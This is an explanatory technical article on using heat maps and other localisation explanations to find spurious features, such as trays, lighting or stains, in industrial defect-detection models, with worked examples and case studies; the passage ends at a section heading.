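# Using localisation explanations to detect spurious features in visual defect detection models

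## How defect detectors and their explanation maps work

Visual defect detection uses cameras and software to find faults in manufactured goods, such as a crack in a bottle, a missing component on a circuit board or a scratch on a tile. A camera photographs each part, and a model decides whether the part is sound or defective. Most recent models are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training tunes these weights until the outputs fit a collection of example images. Training doesn't include a definition of a crack, so the network uses whatever separates the sound examples from the defective ones, which is sometimes the background, the lighting or the clamp that holds the part.

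Engineers can check for this with localisation explanations, which are maps over an image that mark where the model's evidence for its output appears to be. The most common kind is the heat map, or saliency map, which gives every pixel or region an importance score. If the heat map for a "defective" verdict gives the clamp high scores and the part low scores, the model may well be relying on the clamp, but the map may also be wrong. Telling these two cases apart is much of the difficulty in this field.

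### Three kinds of inspection model

A classifier learns from images that are each labelled as a whole, for example as "sound", "defective" or a specific defect type. For a new image, it outputs a score for every label. The training data don't include the defect's location, so any map has to come from a separate calculation on the trained model.

A segmentation model learns from images paired with defect masks, which are the sets of pixels that human annotators have marked as defective. For a new image, it outputs a segmentation map that labels each pixel as defective or sound. This map shows where the model places the defect, but it is only a clue to which parts of the image the model relied on. The network computes each pixel's label from a wide area around it, so in principle it could mark the right pixels because of a fixture next to them.

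An anomaly detector needs only images of sound products for training, and it scores how far a new image departs from them. This suits factories, where defects are rare and nobody can list in advance every form they might take. One type of detector, the autoencoder, is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. After training on sound parts alone, it should rebuild defects badly, so the difference between the original and the copy is large where the defect is. Other detectors use a network already trained on general photographs to describe each small patch of the image in numbers, and then measure how far each patch is from similar patches of sound products. Both types give every location a score, and the highest score often becomes the score of the whole image.

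### Spurious features and the Clever Hans effect

A spurious feature is an image property that helps predict the label in the available data but is not part of the defect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalises this by treating a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where only some features are relevant to solving the task as intended. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, however strong. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. Tray colour, for example, is spurious when the task is to find cracks but relevant when the task is to identify the bench where the photograph was taken.

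Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so a bird classifier can label many images correctly from the background alone. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Inspection data are probably quite prone to this second kind, since a factory may well collect its defective parts at a different time or place from its sound ones. The survey cites a case from sheet-metal manufacturing, where models that predicted product quality from sensor readings relied on production speed rather than the forces on the metal.

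A model shows the Clever Hans effect when it makes a correct prediction from irrelevant features. The effect is named after a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming able to count. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that Hans answered correctly about 90 percent of the time by reacting to the person who asked the question. In their best-known machine example, a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition recognised horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. Neither organisers nor participants noticed for years. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, also found the effect in anomaly detectors that learn without labels.

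Developers normally test a model on images held back from training. If those images come from the same production line as the training images, the test cannot expose a spurious feature, because the feature goes with the same label in both sets and a model that relies on it still scores well. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different portion of the data held back each time, has the same limitation.

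In an invented example, a factory photographs 500 sound parts on a grey tray and 500 defective parts on a blue one. A model that uses only the tray colour, and answers "defective" whenever it is blue, gets all 1,000 images right, including any 200 held back as a test set. If the factory then swaps the trays, so that sound parts lie on blue and defective parts on grey, the model gets every image wrong. A second model, which ignores the tray and classifies parts by the defect itself, is right nine times in ten with either arrangement.

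| Model | Accuracy, old images | Accuracy, tray chosen by coin toss | Accuracy, trays swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the tray | 100% | about 50% | 0% |
| Reads only the defect | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The worse model scores ten points higher on the old images, so a developer who chooses by test score will pick the model that has learned nothing about defects.

Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model reaches them. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to rely on a spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the relevant one, or when the relevant one is noisier. For example, a tray that fills half the picture with a single colour is easier to learn and less noisy than a hairline crack.

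### How the maps are made

The oldest of the common heat maps uses input gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model simple enough to read directly, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, with weights

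$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. One backward pass through the network yields all these derivatives at once. The map shows their absolute size, and for a colour image it takes the largest value over the colour channels.

The gradient measures how strongly the score would react to a tiny change in each pixel, which differs slightly from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, describe two resulting weaknesses. The maps tend to be noisy, and the gradient can vanish where the score has levelled off, so a very important pixel can look unimportant. Integrated gradients, a variant of the method, deals with the levelling-off by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

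Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last such layer, where the responses tend to stand for meaningful parts of objects and still keep their positions. They compute the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map, and average it over the cells of each map, numbered from $p=1$ to $Z$, to get one weight per map:

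$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k(p)}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the operation that engineers call ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

For example, suppose a network has three feature maps that respond in different places. The first has a value of 5 on the crack and a weight of 0.1 for "defective", which gives 0.5. The second has a value of 2 on the blue tray and a weight of 0.9, which gives 1.8. The third has a value of 3 on smooth metal and a weight of −0.4, which gives −1.2 and is set to zero because it is negative. The tray is brightest in the explanation map, even though the network's strongest response was to the crack.

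Removing the negative values limits the map to evidence for the chosen class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than that class. The step also removes evidence against the class. The maps are coarse, with 14 by 14 cells on the networks they used, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. A fine scratch and the edge of a fixture can easily fall into the same cell.

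Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Each unit $k$ shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed:

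$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of input $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. If a unit has relevance 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, it passes back 15 and −5, which still add up to 10. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to roughly the model's output. A negative score marks evidence against the model's prediction.

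Conservation alone guarantees little. Bach and colleagues construct a sharing rule that conserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against the verdict. They present the method as a set of constraints, and different rules that satisfy those constraints can produce different maps. The formula above also needs an adjustment when its denominator is zero.

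Occlusion requires no access to the model's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object or just uses its surroundings, and the same question arises in inspection. In one photograph, covering a dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture stayed visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer was text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel, so a strong response inside a network is a poor guide to what the output depends on.

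Occlusion is slow. Moving a 32-pixel square 8 pixels at a time over an image 224 pixels wide takes 625 runs of the model. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM gave very similar maps in their example with orders of magnitude less computation. A small square can also miss a large feature, such as the colour of a blue tray, because it never hides enough of the tray to stop it looking blue.

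RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many places at once. It multiplies the image $I$ by $N$ random masks $M_i$, runs the model $f$ on each result, and averages the masks with the model's scores as weights:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. Masking each pixel independently would need an enormous number of samples, and slight pixel changes can change a network's score in odd ways. RISE therefore makes each mask by generating a small random grid, enlarging it with soft edges and shifting it at random. In one picture of sheep where a network had found a cow, the RISE map showed that the evidence came from the only black sheep.

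Transformers, a newer family of networks, cut the image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Attention weights set how much information each patch receives from every other patch. A map of these weights alone is incomplete because each transformer layer also copies its input forward unchanged. Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced, accounts for this copying. The version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies to inspection averages each layer's attention matrix over its parallel attention heads, then takes the mean of the result and the identity matrix, which represents the copying. Multiplying the resulting matrices across layers estimates how much each patch contributes to the summary on which the model bases its decision.

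Rollout follows the model's routing of information more closely than a gradient does. Its drawback here is that the map doesn't depend on the class, so "sound" and "defective" share the same map. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout describes propagation through attention, not the exact course of the network's internal states.

An anomaly detector's explanation map can often be computed directly from its score. Kauffmann and colleagues study a simple detector that compares a new image pixel by pixel with stored images of defect-free parts and takes a softened minimum of the squared distances as its score. A squared distance is a sum over pixels, so each pixel's contribution to the distance from the nearest defect-free image is its own squared difference. The map can still mislead a viewer. Suppose one pixel on a scratch differs by 0.6 and 1,000 background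 pixels each differ by 0.02. The scratch contributes 0.36 and the background 0.40. The map would show one bright dot on the scratch and a background that looks dark, even though the background contributed more than half of the score.

### MVTec AD and the AUROC

Many inspection experiments use MVTec AD, a public dataset from MVTec, a machine-vision software company. Its 15 product categories comprise five textures, such as carpet and leather, and ten objects, such as bottles and screws. *Multi-AD* (2026) reports 5,354 images and 73 types of defect. The 3,629 training images show only defect-free products, while the 1,725 test images include both defect-free and defective ones. The dataset's makers produced the defects by hand and drew a mask for each. If a part is missing, the mask covers where it should have been, and doubtful pixels at a defect's border count as defective.

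Each category is a separate dataset, and *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), like much of the field, averages results over the categories. Some are tiny, such as the toothbrush category, which has 60 training images and 42 test images, 30 of them defective.

MVTec AD is a bit too tidy for studying spurious features. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022), a survey, lists overly consistent lighting and heavy alignment in some categories among the dataset's weaknesses. *ISP-AD*, which introduces a dataset of screen-printing defects from a factory floor, argues more broadly that most public inspection data favour ideal imaging conditions, which leads people to overestimate how well methods will work in production. According to MVTec, the successor dataset, MVTec AD 2, includes test images taken under lighting that may not appear in the training data. Such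 a test set can reveal that a model depends on the lighting, but not that it depends on something the dataset's makers didn't vary.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Image AUROC is the probability that a random defective image scores higher than a random sound one, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two defective images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each defective image with each sound one gives six pairs. The defective image scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the image AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The toothbrush images give 30 × 12 = 360 such pairs. The model that uses only the tray would reach a perfect 1.0 on the old images and 0 after the swap.

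Pixel AUROC applies the same calculation to pixels. It is the probability that a random defective pixel scores higher on a map than a random sound pixel. It can be high even when the map highlights the wrong object, because defects are small. Only 2.7% of the pixels in the MVTec AD test set are defective. For example, a map of 10,000 pixels might contain a defect of 100 pixels, each scoring above 9,405 of the 9,900 sound pixels. If the other 495 sound pixels are all on a clamp and score higher than the defect, the pixel AUROC is still 0.95, even though the brightest region on the map is a clamp about five times the size of the defect.

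### Plausibility and faithfulness

Pixel AUROC against a defect mask measures plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with what a human would mark. So does the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest pixel falls on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this agreement on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box around the largest bright region of each map and comparing it with a human's box. Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of the images and input gradients on 61.1%. Both figures include the 30.4% of images where the network had the class wrong.

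Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Petsiuk and colleagues explain why plausibility can't be used to measure it. If a classifier labels a picture "car" because of the road, a map that correctly highlights the road scores poorly on plausibility because it misses the car. Plausibility tests assume that a good model uses the object, as Li and colleagues also note, but a search for spurious features is meant to check that assumption.

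Measuring faithfulness requires a perturbation test, which changes or hides part of the image and measures how the output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two that many others have adopted. Deletion removes pixels in the map's order of importance, most important first. If the map is faithful, the class probability should fall sharply early on. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blurred image, and the probability should rise early.

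Neither test is fully reliable. Li and colleagues object that the altered images no longer resemble the training data, so the output may change a lot even when the hidden pixels were irrelevant. The alteration can also introduce misleading features. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region revealed on a plain background, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon.

An explanation map can highlight the defect or another part of the image, and the method that produced it can be faithful or unfaithful to the model, which gives four cases.

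| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Map on the defect | The model uses the defect | False reassurance: the model may be using something else |
| Map off the defect | The model uses a spurious feature, or the mask leaves out part of the defect | False alarm: the model may be using the defect |

False reassurance is probably the most serious of these errors, since a factory will install the model and stop looking for problems. A false alarm wastes effort, and it can do harm if somebody then retrains a sound model to avoid a feature it never used. The two cases in each row produce maps that look the same, so neither closer inspection nor comparison with the defect mask will tell them apart.

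A perturbation test can show whether a model relies on a particular feature, at least when engineers already suspect that feature. In the tray example, an engineer could recolour the blue tray grey in a few pictures of defective parts and run the model again. Both colours occur in the training images, so the edit introduces little that is unfamiliar to the model. If the "defective" score falls sharply, the model was relying on the tray, regardless of which areas the heat map highlighted.

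## Comparing a map with the marked defect in circuit boards and segmentation models

### Faulty connectors on circuit boards

A printed circuit board may fail because of one small connector, but a "faulty" label applies to the whole photograph. Arrighi, Barbon Junior and Pellegrino (2023), in *Explainable Automated Anomaly Recognition in Failure Analysis*, trained a deep neural network on pictures of circuit boards labelled only as faulty or not faulty. To see whether the network had found the faulty connectors anyway, they made maps with class activation mapping tools, a family that includes Grad-CAM, but the maps didn't seem to align well with the connectors.

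This mismatch could mean that the network ignored the connectors or that the maps were wrong. Arrighi and colleagues tested how faithful the maps were to the network and found that the maps often seemed to miss the features that mattered to its decisions. They then masked out the faulty connectors in the original images and ran the network again, but its predictions did not change significantly.

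The masking result is stronger evidence than the mismatch because it doesn't depend on a map. If the network had recognised the boards by their faulty connectors, hiding those connectors should have changed its prediction. Arrighi and colleagues conclude only that the network "possibly" failed to learn features of real failures, and the caution seems right. A blanked-out connector may look like a missing one, so the network could keep predicting "faulty" because of the patch. Masking a connector on a sound board would check for this, since a patch that acts as a defect should change the prediction to "faulty" there too. The experiment also doesn't show what the network did use, and finding out would require hiding or altering other parts of the board.

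### Maps judged by eye

A more recent circuit-board study, *Explainable AI Methods for Identification of Glue Volume Deficiencies* (Tziolas, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2025), uses its maps as a display for operators. Its system checks how much protective glue a machine has put on a board. Production staff made 100 boards, each with four identical circuits, and classed 24 as having too little glue, 18 as good and 58 as having too much. One network finds and crops the circuits, and a second assigns the glue class with 92.2% accuracy. A model that always predicted "too much" would be right for 58% of the boards, so the classifier has learned something correlated with the glue class.

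The system then produces maps with Grad-CAM and Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP compares the network's activity on an image with its activity on a set of reference images, and divides the difference in output among the pixels. The maps are meant to give operators insight into the classifier's decisions. The accuracy figure measures only the classifier's performance, not whether the maps are correct.

Comparing these maps with the glue would not tell an engineer much. The glue runs around the edge of each circuit in all three classes, so a map that highlights the glue line looks right whichever class the network predicts. The network might still be judging the shade of the glue instead of its amount. Tziolas and colleagues photographed the boards under varying ambient light, and with only 18 good boards, the lighting could correlate with the class by chance. An engineer could test this by changing the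 brightness of a picture without altering the glue line.

Maps of single examples can still be informative. *SolderNet* (2022), a study of solder-joint inspection, describes maps for four images of solder defects. In one image, the joint is well formed and the defect is a splash of solder in the top-right corner. The map marks the splash and not the joint, so a reviewer who expected it to mark the joint would have wrongly suspected a spurious feature. Four images are too few to show how often the maps mark the defect this well.

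Elion, Tabti and Budynek, in *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection*, also judged maps on a few examples. Their classifiers, for metal castings and steel strip, were at least 98.7% accurate. They recommend Grad-CAM over occlusion, partly because its highlights were tighter. Tightness is a risky criterion for finding spurious features, because a network that relies on something broad, such as lighting, ought to produce a broad map. They suspected that lighting was why the classifier seemed to have wrongly called one casting defective. They left a numerical comparison with segmentation masks to future work.

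An experiment on carbon-fibre aircraft parts shows how much a map's appearance and its faithfulness can differ. Meister, Wermes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep learning classifier decisions for optical detection of manufacturing defects*, used a laser scanner to record the height of the laid fibre. A network sorted the scans into six classes: wrinkles, twists, foreign bodies, gaps, overlapping strips and no defect. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, matched the defect region quite well for gaps, overlapping strips and foreign bodies, but only partly for the other classes. The Deep SHAP maps looked worse. They were noisy, and those for gaps and overlapping strips resembled the map for a defect-free part.

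The researchers then set each map's most important pixels to zero and measured how much the network's output for the class changed. Removing the 8% of pixels that Deep SHAP ranked highest changed the output by more than 150% for every class except foreign bodies. Removing the top 8% from Guided Grad-CAM changed it less than removing 8% at random, even though Guided Grad-CAM's maps looked better.

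Guided Grad-CAM's highest-ranked pixels did matter, since its output curve rose steeply over the first 1% of pixels for almost all classes. The result therefore doesn't quite make the method worse than guessing. Meister and colleagues also warn that they had few images. Zeros scattered over a height scan look like pits, and a noisy map scatters them more widely than a compact one. This may inflate the scores of both Deep SHAP and random removal. Still, nobody could have predicted the removal test's result by looking at the maps.

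### Overlap and its chance level

Overlap measures replace the eye with a number. They first need a region, so an engineer picks a cut-off and keeps, say, the brightest 20% of the heat map. If $A$ is that region and $M$ is the defect mask, two common measures are

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|A\cap M|}{|M|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the map's highlighted region and the marked defect, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Coverage is the share of the defect that the map highlights. Highlighting areas outside the defect lowers IoU but doesn't affect coverage. Cosine similarity compares the map's scores with the defect mask without applying a cut-off to the scores.

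Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. Take an image of 10,000 pixels with a defect mask of 200 pixels, or 2%, and a map that highlights 2,000 pixels, or 20%. Suppose that the map has nothing to do with the defect and falls anywhere with equal probability. Each defective pixel then has a 20% chance of lying inside the map, so the expected overlap is 40 pixels and the expected coverage is 20%. The union is about 200 + 2,000 − 40 = 2,160 pixels, which gives an IoU of roughly 40/2,160, or 0.019. (This is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages.)

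| Share of image highlighted | Coverage by chance | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.020 | 0.02 |

Throughout the table, the defect covers 2% of the image. A map that highlights a fifth of the image can't score above 0.10 on IoU even if it contains the whole defect, so an IoU of 0.08 would be close to the best possible for that map. A coverage of 50% would be well above chance for the same map, but no better than chance for one that highlights half the image. Both scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how much of the image the map highlights.

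The calculation assumes that the map and the defect fall independently across the whole image, but photographers tend to centre their subject. If the defect and the highlighted region always lie within the central quarter of the image, the map fills 2,000 of those 2,500 pixels, so its expected coverage is 80% even if it does not respond to defects.

The mask also can't be assumed to be the correct answer. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) notes that explanations lack a ground truth, and that labelling one is a more detailed causal task than assigning a class. A defect mask records where the damage is, but not which pixels a model needs to recognise it, which might be only the edge or might include some of the sound surface for contrast.

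### Crossing maps with masks from other images

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) estimates the chance level from the data instead of assuming that defects can fall anywhere. The method compares each map with the mask of its own image, and then with the masks of other defective images. If a detector responds to the defect in a given image, its map should agree with that image's mask more often than with the others.

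The comparison counts an event only if the detector raises an alarm. Deng sets the alarm threshold from the scores of 150 sound images, so that, with about 95% confidence, at most 10% of sound images will exceed it. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if image $j$ raises an alarm and its highest-scoring locations touch the mask of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ defective images,

$$p_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_{ii}, \qquad p_{\text{crossed}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}$$

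and the lift is the paired rate minus the crossed rate.

In an invented example, three images have a defect on the left, in the centre and on the right. One detector raises an alarm on every image and always points to the centre. It hits the image's own mask in one of three cases, and another image's mask in two of six crossed pairs. Its paired and crossed rates are therefore both 1/3, and its lift is zero. A second detector points to each defect correctly, so its paired rate is 1, its crossed rate is 0 and its lift is 1.

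Deng tested three detectors on 120 images of small point defects from the ISP-AD screen-printing data, taken in three optical imaging modes (LSM-1, LSM-2 and ASM). The first, PatchCore, compares each new patch with the nearest stored patch from defect-free images. The second works in a similar way but represents patches with DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. The third follows PaDiM, which models how defect-free patches vary at each position. Deng repeated the tests with three different splits of the defect-free images.

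The detectors raised 378 alarms on defective images, and in 230 of them (61%) the highest-scoring locations touched the right mask. But after the correction, only one of the nine combinations of detector and imaging mode had a lift whose 95% interval lay entirely above zero.

Deng ran a second test on the Magnetic Tile Defect dataset, with patch memories built on a convolutional network (Wide ResNet-50) and on a transformer (ViT-B/16). Deng fixed this procedure before looking at the results.

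| Detector and data | Alarm rate on defective images | Paired rate | Crossed rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ISP-AD LSM-2 | 70.7% | 0.687 | 0.680 | 0.007 |
| DINOv2, ISP-AD ASM | 70.7% | 0.382 | 0.123 | 0.259 |
| PatchCore, ISP-AD ASM | 35.0% | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Wide ResNet-50, Magnetic Tile | 37.2% | 0.260 | 0.058 | 0.203 |
| ViT-B/16, Magnetic Tile | 36.5% | 0.301 | 0.069 | 0.231 |

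The corrected overlap figures give clear evidence that the detector responded to the particular defect in only one combination, DINOv2 on ASM. DINOv2's raw overlap was much higher on LSM-2, where 97% of its alarms touched the right mask, compared with 54% on ASM. But on LSM-2, masks from other images fit its maps almost as well as the right ones.

The magnetic tiles gave clear evidence with both networks, at about 20 and 23 extra hits per 100 defective images. Some of these extra hits might have occurred because each type of defect has its own usual position, so Deng also crossed masks only between images with the same type of defect. The extra hits fell slightly, to 18.5 and 21.0 per 100. Deng chose this check after seeing the main result, which makes it slightly weaker evidence.

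A lift near zero doesn't show that a detector ignores defects. If every defect is in the centre, a perfect detector's map always touches the mask for its own image, but it also touches the masks for all the other images, so the lift is zero. Deng acknowledges that the test can hardly separate defects that share both appearance and position. A positive lift is still good evidence that the detector responds to the individual defect.

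PatchCore's alarms on ASM are more suspicious. It raised 43 alarms in 123 evaluations of defective images, but the highest score touched the marked defect in only three. Its false-alarm rate on sound images was 6.8%, which would account for about eight alarms, so the defective images set off about 35 more than expected. They may differ from the sound images in some other way, or the defects may disturb the surface beyond their masks. Deng's test locates images that deserve a perturbation test, though it isn't designed to identify the cause.

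### Segmentation maps and evidence from the background

A segmentation map predicts a label for each pixel but doesn't show what evidence the model used. Suppose that in every training image, cracks appear beside a certain bolt. A segmentation model might learn to mark thin dark lines only when the bolt is nearby. Its maps would closely match the defect masks, with an IoU of about 0.9, and would never include the bolt. If a crack appeared on the part away from the bolt, the model would miss it.

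An ordinary heat map of such a model may not help much. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues observe in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that heat maps for segmentation and object-detection models typically resemble the predicted mask or box. Their method, L-CRP, therefore splits up the evidence before mapping it. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through the network as shares of relevance.

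For a segmentation model, L-CRP explains the set of pixels that the model has assigned to one class. Each of these pixels starts with its own class score as relevance, and pixels assigned to other classes start with zero. For an object detector, L-CRP starts from the class score of a single predicted box.

Dreyer and colleagues then propagate the relevance back to a chosen layer of the network and treat each channel of that layer (the output of one filter) as a separate latent feature, or "concept". They sum a channel's relevance over all positions to get its importance for this prediction. A channel can respond strongly and still have little relevance, for example because it responds to another object in the picture.

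To find which pixels made one channel relevant, L-CRP sets the relevance of all the other channels in the layer to zero and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. This produces a heat map for that channel alone. To interpret the channel, the researchers collect the images in which it was most relevant and look for what those images have in common.

Separating the heat map by channel can reveal evidence that is hard to see in an ordinary heat map. Suppose the evidence for a frisbee consists of 7 units from a disc channel and 3 from a dog channel. The 7 units fall on a small disc and the 3 spread over a large dog, so the disc is bright in an ordinary heat map and the dog is nearly invisible. In the dog channel's own map, the dog is the brightest object.

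Finally, a context score measures how much of a channel's evidence lies outside the object. For channel $i$ and $n$ images $x_j$, it is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_{p\,\notin\,\text{object}} a^{+}_{p,i}(x_j)}{\sum_{p} a^{+}_{p,i}(x_j)}$$

where $a^{+}_{p,i}$ is the positive relevance of pixel $p$ in the channel's map. If 85 of 100 units fall outside the object's mask or box, that image contributes 0.85. The score needs the masks or boxes that annotators have already drawn, and engineers can use it to sort hundreds of channels and inspect the most suspicious ones first.

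Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on street scenes and everyday photographs, using two segmentation models and two object detectors. In one test they replaced or blended the background with grey, random colours or noise, and checked whether relevance changed the most in channels with high context scores. The correlation was 0.69 for L-CRP and 0.25 for Grad-CAM. Scores from raw channel activity correlated nearly as well, at 0.65, but overestimated how much the channels used the background. The test is a little circular, because it measures the change in each channel's relevance and not in the model's output.

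Their other tests do measure the output. L-CRP indicated that an object detector used dog features to find frisbees. When the researchers edited the dog out of a picture, the detector missed the frisbee. They also switched off the network's dog channels while leaving the pictures intact. This lowered the frisbee score by about 6% when a dog was present and had no significant effect otherwise. So the detector used the dog, but the 6% effect is modest, and one edited picture isn't enough to tell how often detection depends on the dog.

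The result was similar for surfboards and people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, while only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Switching off the person channels hurt surfboard detection more than switching off the surfboard channels hurt person detection, and in some pictures switching off three background channels made the detector miss the board. Arrighi and colleagues recommended object detection as a remedy for their circuit-board classifier, but these results suggest that training a model with locations doesn't stop it from using the surroundings, at least when an object nearly always appears alongside the same things.

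However, some evidence from outside a mask is valid. For example, a shadow beside a bump may be the best sign that the surface is raised. The context score identifies channels that use the surroundings, but a person still has to judge whether that use is spurious.

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) applies a related idea to inspection images, including circuit boards. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activity as many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature gets a description and a label. "Bent or misaligned header pins" on a circuit board is labelled an anomaly, while a dark smudge on the fabric behind some capsules is labelled a distractor. Suppressing or amplifying a feature changes PatchCore's anomaly map, so a user can see how much of the map comes from the smudge.

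### Predicted defects that spill onto stains

Stains and fingerprints are a common problem in surface inspection because they can look like damage. In *Sequential PatchCore*, Mao, Fulir and colleagues (2025) measured how often an anomaly detector labels them as defective. They photographed 18 aluminium plates, seven of which had scratches, bumps and dents. They put water stains, fingerprints and numbered stickers on one side of the defective plates and none on the sound plates. A detector that responded only to these marks could still tell the defective plates from the sound ones, so a score for whole plates would be misleading. The researchers instead counted how much of each kind of mark the detector labelled as defective.

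They trained their version of PatchCore on photographs of clean plates and, separately, on two sets of computer-generated images. The two sets had identical surface textures and differed only in whether they included water stains.

| Kind of mark | Share of area marked, real training images | Synthetic, no stains | Synthetic, with stains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 80.5% | 82.6% | 72.9% |
| Bump | 49.7% | 33.7% | 31.4% |
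| Dent | 96.0% | 93.1% | 85.3% |
| Water stain | 23.5% | 15.3% | 5.3% |
| Fingerprint | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Sticker | 34.0% | 30.5% | 23.4% |

After training on real images, the detector marked nearly a quarter of the stained area as defective. It marked at least one pixel as defective in 76% of the individual stains and 94% of the fingerprints. Mao and colleagues saw that the false marks on stains were mostly near overexposed areas or near the edges of real defects, where the detector marked the stain as part of the defect.

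These figures show that the output includes areas an inspector would want left out, but not that the detector needed a stain to find the scratch next to it. The detector scores whole patches, then enlarges and blurs the resulting map, so a strong response to a scratch can spread onto a neighbouring stain that contributed nothing. The detector may also mark a stain with no defect nearby. This is consistent with its training, since the clean plates it learned from contain no stains, and it is a false alarm only because the customer doesn't count stains as defects.

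Removing a stain and photographing the same scratch again would be a more direct test. Mao and colleagues explain that this is difficult with real metal because handling and small changes in position alter the surface's appearance, so they compared synthetic training sets instead. Adding stains to the training images cut the share of stained area that the detector marked from 15.3% to 5.3%, or by about two thirds. Some of that drop is probably due to a stricter alarm threshold, because the detector also marked less of everything else. But the marked share fell by only 8% for dents and by 23% for stickers, which appeared in neither training set, so most of the drop for stains seems to come from the detector learning that stains are normal.

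Learning this made the detector somewhat less sensitive to real damage, probably because water stains and dents look alike. After further training on real images, it marked more of the dents and bumps but less of the scratches, and the average share of defects it detected fell from 97.3% to 95.5%. Its precision, the share of marked pixels that were on defects, rose from 23.3% to 50.3%. The detector trained on real images alone was less precise, at 35.7%, but it found more of the defects, 98.9% on average.

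## Three anomaly detectors that flagged defects for the wrong reasons

An anomaly detector can separate defective products from sound ones even when its heat map highlights a different part of the image from the defect. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for this problem in three common detectors and proposed a measure of it, the Clever Hans score. They used the 15 categories of MVTec AD and also MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and added stripes. The score requires knowing which pixels are anomalous, and the researchers could determine this in both datasets.

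### Features, distances and pooling

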